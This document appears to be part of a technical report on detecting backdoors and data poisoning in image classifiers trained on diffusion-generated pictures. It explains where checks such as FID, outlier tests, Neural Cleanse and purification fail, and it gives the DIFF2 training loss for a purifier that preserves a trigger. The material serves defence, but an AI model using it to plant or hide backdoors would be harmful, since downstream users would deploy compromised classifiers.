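to the score, where n and m are the numbers of generated and real images, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the features. With 100 images on each side, the addition is 2 per cent of that variance. With 5,000 it is 0.04 per cent. The covariance part has a similar problem. Inception-V3 gives 2,048 features per image, and 1,000 images can vary in at most 999 independent directions, so the estimated covariance misses some of the true spread.

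A user should therefore score every class with the same number of images and look for one that stands out, though an unusual class doesn't prove an attack. Comparing two random halves of the real images in a class shows how large the score can be by chance, provided each half is as large as the sets in the main comparison.

A simpler check for a trigger that stays in the same place is to average all the generated pictures of a class and subtract the average of the real ones. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a CIFAR-10 pixel has a standard deviation of about 60, so the difference between two averages of 1,000 pictures has a standard deviation of about 2.7. SIG's stripes have an amplitude of 40 and should be easy to see if the generator reproduces them at close to full strength. U-COMBAT's fixed pattern changes a pixel by at most 10 levels, which might still show. COMBAT's pattern differs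 from picture to picture, so it would partly cancel out. This calculation suggests that the check is worth running, since it takes little computation, but Lu and colleagues did not test it.

### How many pictures should someone look at?

If a share r of the images is poisoned, the chance that n randomly chosen images are all clean is (1−r)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one poisoned image, a reviewer needs

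n = ln 0.05 / ln(1−r)

| Share poisoned | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 28.5% | 9 |
| 2.7% | 110 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The rates of 28.5 and 2.7 per cent are the highest and lowest among the generators that Aiken and colleagues used to train classifiers, with the standard sampler and ordinary noise. Each rate is a share of the affected class, and the user does not know which class that is. The set with the 2.7 per cent rate had 40 classes, so only 0.07 per cent of all its images were poisoned. A reviewer could look at 110 images from every class, 4,400 in total, or at about 4,437 chosen at random from the whole set. The effort is nearly the same, but an odd picture is easier to notice when the images are sorted by class.

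The formula assumes the reviewer recognises every poisoned image. If they notice only one in five, the effective rate falls from 2.7 to 0.54 per cent, and the number of images they need to check rises to 554 per class. TEMPO-Diffusion's magenta square is hard to miss, but reviewers might overlook a subtler mark.

The Data-Chain Backdoor is hard to catch because a reviewer may see its pattern without recognizing it as a sign of poisoning. If every golf ball picture in the generator's training data had faint stripes, the reviewer will probably notice them in the first generated golf ball. But they may take the stripes for a quirk of the generator, since all the other generated golf balls have them too. Clean photographs of golf balls would give the reviewer something to compare the generated images with.

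### Outlier tests on learned features

Software can also look for images that a classifier processes unusually. The user trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image. Two well-known tests then examine these activations one class at a time.

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction v in which the features of a class vary most. Each image gets the score

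τ_i = ((h_i − h̄)·v)²

where h_i is the image's feature vector and h̄ is the class average. The user removes the images with the highest scores and retrains. In their experiments, this removed many and often all of the poisoned images. Backdoored test pictures then fooled the retrained network almost as rarely as one trained on clean data, with a difference of at most 1 per cent.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) relies on the idea that a network assigns clean and poisoned images to the same class for different reasons. For example, it recognises a real stop sign by its usual features, but a poisoned image labelled as a stop sign by the features of some other sign plus the trigger. The test compresses the network's activations into a few dimensions and divides them into two clusters. If the two clusters fit the data well, the user treats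 the smaller one as poison.

Both tests need clean images to be the majority of the class. Suppose poisoned images make up a share p of a class, the trigger shifts their features by a distance D, and other differences are small. The class average lies between the two groups, so the spectral scores are

(1−p)²·D² for poisoned images and p²·D² for clean ones

When the fraction of poisoned images, p, is 0.1, poisoned images score 81 times as high as clean ones. When p is 0.5, the scores are equal. Above 0.5, clean images score higher, so the test removes them. When p is 1, every image contains the trigger, so the average includes it in full and the trigger adds nothing to any score.

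The main version of the Data-Chain Backdoor mixes real and generated pictures equally, so p should be close to 0.5. Clustering would then find two groups of about the same size, with no smaller one to remove. It might also separate the real pictures from the generated ones in every class, even if the generator is clean. A user who trains only on generated pictures has no clean majority.

Removing 15 per cent of each class, a common setting, would not be enough either. If half of a class is poisoned, 41 per cent of the remaining images are still poisoned even if the scores rank the images perfectly.

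A recent result may show this weakness. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of the training set poisoned. Clustering caught none of the poisoned images, and the spectral scores had an AUROC of 0.545, barely better than chance. The paper attributes the clustering result to a rule that flags only small clusters, but does not explain the spectral result. If the attack moved all its images into one class, they would have made up about half of that class, and the calculation above predicts an AUROC close to 0.5.

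Correct labels cause a separate problem, because a correctly labelled picture has all the ordinary features of its class as well as the trigger. Two attacks on photographs illustrate this, though they go further and leave the trigger itself out of the poisoned pictures:

- *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave the spectral test the advantage of knowing which class was poisoned. The test flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, it caught none of them, and in its best case about half.
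- *Sleeper Agent* (2021) still succeeded 37 per cent of the time after the spectral test and 15 per cent after clustering. Clustering also reduced the classifier's accuracy to 72 per cent, compared with 90 per cent after the spectral test.

The tests fail under other conditions too. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) hid triggers in the frequencies of an image, and neither method separated the poisoned images from the clean ones when the poisoned images made up 0.4 per cent of the training data. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) planted several backdoors at once. The spectral test was the best of the established defences on CIFAR-10 but failed on German traffic signs.

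All of these experiments used poisoned photographs. Pan and colleagues tested three other detectors on images from a poisoned diffusion model, and the detectors did better on those images than on the original training set. Their poisoned training images had wrong labels and visible triggers, so the results provide little evidence about images with faint triggers and correct labels. Lu and colleagues tested only defences on the finished classifier, and Aiken and colleagues tested only a search of the generator, so we can only predict how well the outlier tests would work against those two attacks. TEMPO-Diffusion should be the easier of the two to detect, because most pictures in the affected class are clean.

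A check that compares images with a trusted reference would not need most of the images to be clean. *SAGE* (2026) proposes cleaning poisoned training data based on its similarity to verified examples. The main difficulty for someone using synthetic data is keeping enough verified images of every class.

### What accuracy on real images reveals

The best way to detect untargeted damage is to test the classifier on real pictures kept entirely separate from the generator. A classifier that has learned the wrong things from blurred or mislabelled images makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs. The PCDM attack on federated training, for instance, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by as much as 18 points. On handwritten digits it lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, which a user might not notice.

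The same test does not reveal a backdoor, because none of its pictures contain the trigger. Poisoning may slightly lower accuracy on clean pictures, but usually by too little to stand out. Classifiers with a Data-Chain Backdoor were 0.14 to 0.38 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than one trained with a clean generator. With 10,000 test pictures and an accuracy of 94 per cent, the sampling error of a single measurement is about 0.24 points. On the North American traffic signs in CALISA, TEMPO-Diffusion's most successful attack fooled the classifier every time and lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by 0.70 points, or 56 additional mistakes on 8,000 test pictures. A user who had a clean generator for comparison might notice this, but could use that generator instead.

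Real pictures become more useful once another check has suggested a possible trigger. If the average generated golf ball has stripes, the user can add those stripes to real pictures of other objects and measure how often the classifier classifies them as golf balls, which is the attack success rate.

### Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning

Neural Cleanse searches the finished classifier for a trigger. For each label y, it looks for a pattern Δ and a mask M that make the classifier assign real pictures to y:

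minimise CE(f((1−M)·x + M·Δ), y) + λ·‖M‖₁

CE is the classification error, and the second term keeps the mask small. Making the classifier label any picture a golf ball should normally require changing a large part of the picture. If the classifier has a backdoor for golf balls, a small patch may be enough. The user compares the mask sizes for all labels and calculates an anomaly index, which measures how far the smallest mask lies from the median. An index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

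Lu and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to classifiers trained with their fine-tuned Stable Diffusion generators. It missed the backdoor with both triggers, SIG and U-COMBAT. The index for U-COMBAT was lower than for the original COMBAT attack. For SIG, one likely reason is that its stripes cover the whole picture. They change a pixel by about 25 levels on average, while a mask that mixes in another colour can typically change it by about 128. The mask would therefore need a total weight of roughly a fifth of the picture, which is not especially small. TEMPO-Diffusion's square trigger suits Neural Cleanse better, but Aiken and colleagues did not try the method. *Sleeper Agent* also used a patch as its trigger, but the affected class's Neural Cleanse index never rose above 2.

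Fine-Pruning removes neurons that respond weakly to clean pictures, on the theory that backdoors rely on those neurons. Lu and colleagues removed more and more neurons but never reached a point where accuracy was high and attack success was low. Stripes may activate the same neurons as ordinary textures and edges, so pruning would damage both. The full method also retrains the network on clean data after pruning, but Lu and colleagues describe only the pruning, so their test may understate how well the full method works.

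Any defence of this kind needs clean pictures from a source other than the suspect generator. If a user tested for inactive neurons with generated golf balls, the stripes would activate the neurons that the method should remove.

A user can also filter pictures once the classifier is in use. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* describes Februus, a defence that finds the region of a picture that most influences the classifier's answer and removes it if it looks suspicious. This approach makes sense for a sticker on a road sign, but a pattern spread over the whole picture has no single region to remove.

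### Purifying images with another diffusion model

Users can also try to clean pictures with a diffusion model by adding a moderate amount of noise and having the model remove it, hoping that the trigger disappears too. At step 75 of the standard linear schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 32 brightness levels relative to the picture, which is more than any single-pixel change from COMBAT or Narcissus. Fine patterns resemble noise and should tend to disappear. Broad stripes look more like shading, so they may survive for the same reason that generators reproduce them well.

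Pan and colleagues describe two 2023 refinements of this idea. One purifies the picture in two passes, first treating the regions that matter most to the classifier and then the rest. The other blurs or otherwise degrades the picture to damage the trigger, then uses the degraded picture to guide the diffusion model as it restores the details.

The purifier can have a backdoor of its own, as Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*. Their attack, DIFF2, starts with a faint pattern that fools image classifiers. An ordinary purifier would remove it. The attacker therefore trains the purifier on clean pictures x and on pictures x_r that contain the pattern:

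L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + λ·‖ε* − ε_θ(x_{r,t}, t)‖²

Both terms are the ordinary training loss, each with its own noise sample, ε or ε*. The network learns to denoise pictures with the pattern just as it does clean ones, so it removes the noise and leaves the pattern in place.

On CIFAR-10, a classifier behind an untampered purifier got 11.6 per cent of triggered pictures wrong, hardly more than the 10.8 per cent of clean pictures it got wrong. With the tampered purifier, it got 81.7 per cent of triggered pictures wrong. The tampering lowered accuracy on clean pictures only from 89.2 to 89.0 per cent, and accuracy on pictures altered by a standard attack, which the purifier is meant to counter, only from 86.3 to 84.5 per cent.

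An attacker can compromise a clean purifier without supplying it, by poisoning images that a user might collect to fine-tune it. When Li and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of these images, the attack succeeded 74.9 per cent of the time. It transferred poorly to a vision transformer, a different type of classifier, succeeding 35.4 per cent of the time when the attacker had designed the pattern on a standard network. Including a vision transformer in the design raised this to 57.3 per cent.

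They also propose a way to detect the tampering. The user adds noise to clean pictures until almost nothing of them remains, has the purifier generate new pictures from the noise, and classifies the results. A clean purifier should produce a variety of classes, while a tampered one also generates pictures with the pattern, many of which the classifier assigns to the attacker's class. In a test of ten clean and ten tampered purifiers, the two groups differed clearly when the attacker targeted a particular class but overlapped when the attacker only wanted wrong answers.

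These experiments purified the inputs to an already trained classifier, not a training set, but the loss shows what could go wrong when purifying training data. A diffusion model preserves whatever it has learned to treat as normal, so if a generator has learned to draw striped golf balls, the stripes could survive when it is used to clean its own output. It would be safer to use a purifier from a different supplier, preferably one built on a different base model.

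### Signatures, records and independent generators

Other controls check where the generator and the images came from. A publisher can compute a cryptographic hash of a model's files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and sign it with a private key. Users can then check the signature to confirm that they have the files the publisher released. This protects them from altered copies on other websites, but not from a publisher who is the attacker or who unknowingly trained the model on poisoned images.

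Users can keep similar records for each generated image, including the generator's hash, the prompt, the random seed and the sampler settings. If someone later discovers a backdoor in the generator, the user can find and remove every image it made. A generator should also produce nearly the same picture again with the same seed, software and settings, so a buyer of synthetic data could regenerate a sample of the images and compare them with the ones supplied. That would catch a supplier who added a trigger to the finished files or changed the images partway through denoising.

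Using several independent generators limits the damage from any one of them. Suppose half of each class is real and the other half comes equally from three generators, one of which puts a trigger on every golf ball. The poisoned share of the golf ball class is then 16.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the poisoned generator had supplied all the synthetic images. In the idealised spectral test, poisoned images score 25 times as high as clean ones at the lower share, but the same as clean ones at the higher share. The benefit depends on the generators being independent, and three fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could all have inherited a flaw from the same base model.

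Official guidance recommends several of these measures. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to track the origin of their training data, verify the data with hashes and use digital signatures for trusted versions. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a March 2025 report from the US standards institute NIST, classifies poisoning attacks and known mitigations, and warns that the mitigations have limits. The experiments on poisoned generators measured FID and clean accuracy and tested Neural Cleanse and pruning, but did not measure how much signing or record-keeping would help.

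### Evidence of real incidents

Li and colleagues cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, as evidence that attackers use this route. They do not say whether any were diffusion models. A malicious model file can also harm the computer that opens it by running hidden code, without involving poisoned images. The discovery therefore shows that people upload harmful models, but not that a generator tainted anyone's training data.

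Lu and colleagues, Aiken and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues all built the poisoned generators they studied. A lack of known victims would be only weak reassurance, because a successful attack of this kind leaves the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged. The classifier's owner might learn of the backdoor only when someone used it, and could still mistake the result for an ordinary error.

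### An example pipeline

Suppose a company wants a classifier for ten classes of object and has 1,200 photographs of each. It keeps 200 per class for testing and uses the other 1,000 for training. It then downloads a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion and uses it to generate another 1,000 pictures per class.

The company first verifies the model's signature and searches the weights for a trigger. Such a search focuses on the first denoising step, but it worked better against TEMPO-Diffusion than that focus would suggest. Aiken and colleagues used a version of Elijah adapted to their models and generated 512 pictures to test each recovered pattern. They recovered a pattern that produced more marked pictures than usual in all 15 attempts on German signs and 12 of 15 on CALISA. With the same setting, they failed every time on CIFAR-10.

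Next, someone compares 110 generated pictures from each class with real ones, which takes about an hour and a half at five seconds per picture. Software compares the class averages, and an independent classifier checks that each picture matches its label. Finally, the company trains one classifier with the generated pictures and one without, and tests both on the 2,000 photographs it kept back. At about 85 per cent accuracy, the sampling error is about 0.8 percentage points, so the test can reveal only fairly large drops in accuracy.

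| Attack | Checks that should catch it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-Chain Backdoor with stripes on every golf ball | Class averages; viewing beside real pictures | Overall FID, clean accuracy, Neural Cleanse, pruning, outlier tests |
| Data-Chain Backdoor with a fine pattern that varies | None reliably; mixing in other generators would dilute it | The same checks, and probably class averages and viewing |
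| TEMPO-Diffusion with wrong labels on 2.7% of one class | Viewing 110 pictures per class; the label check | Overall FID, clean accuracy |
| Nightshade, with cows in place of cars | Viewing a few pictures; the label check; accuracy on cars | The signature, if the publisher trained on the poisoned pictures |
| Blurred or noisy pictures in every class | Viewing; accuracy on real pictures if the damage is large | Outlier tests that look for a small group |
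| A trigger that works only from special starting noise | A search of the weights, in some cases | Every check on the data, because the pictures are normal |
| An altered copy of a trustworthy model | The signature | Depends on the alteration |
| A supplier that adds a faint trigger to finished pictures | Regenerating a sample from the records | Viewing, clean accuracy, a search of the generator's weights |

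Experiments support the entries on FID and clean accuracy for the Data-Chain Backdoor and TEMPO-Diffusion. They also support the entries on Neural Cleanse and pruning for the Data-Chain Backdoor's fine-tuned generators. Most of the other entries are inferences from how the attacks and checks work. The fine pattern in the second row is the hardest for the company to catch, but generators also reproduce such patterns less reliably than stripes.
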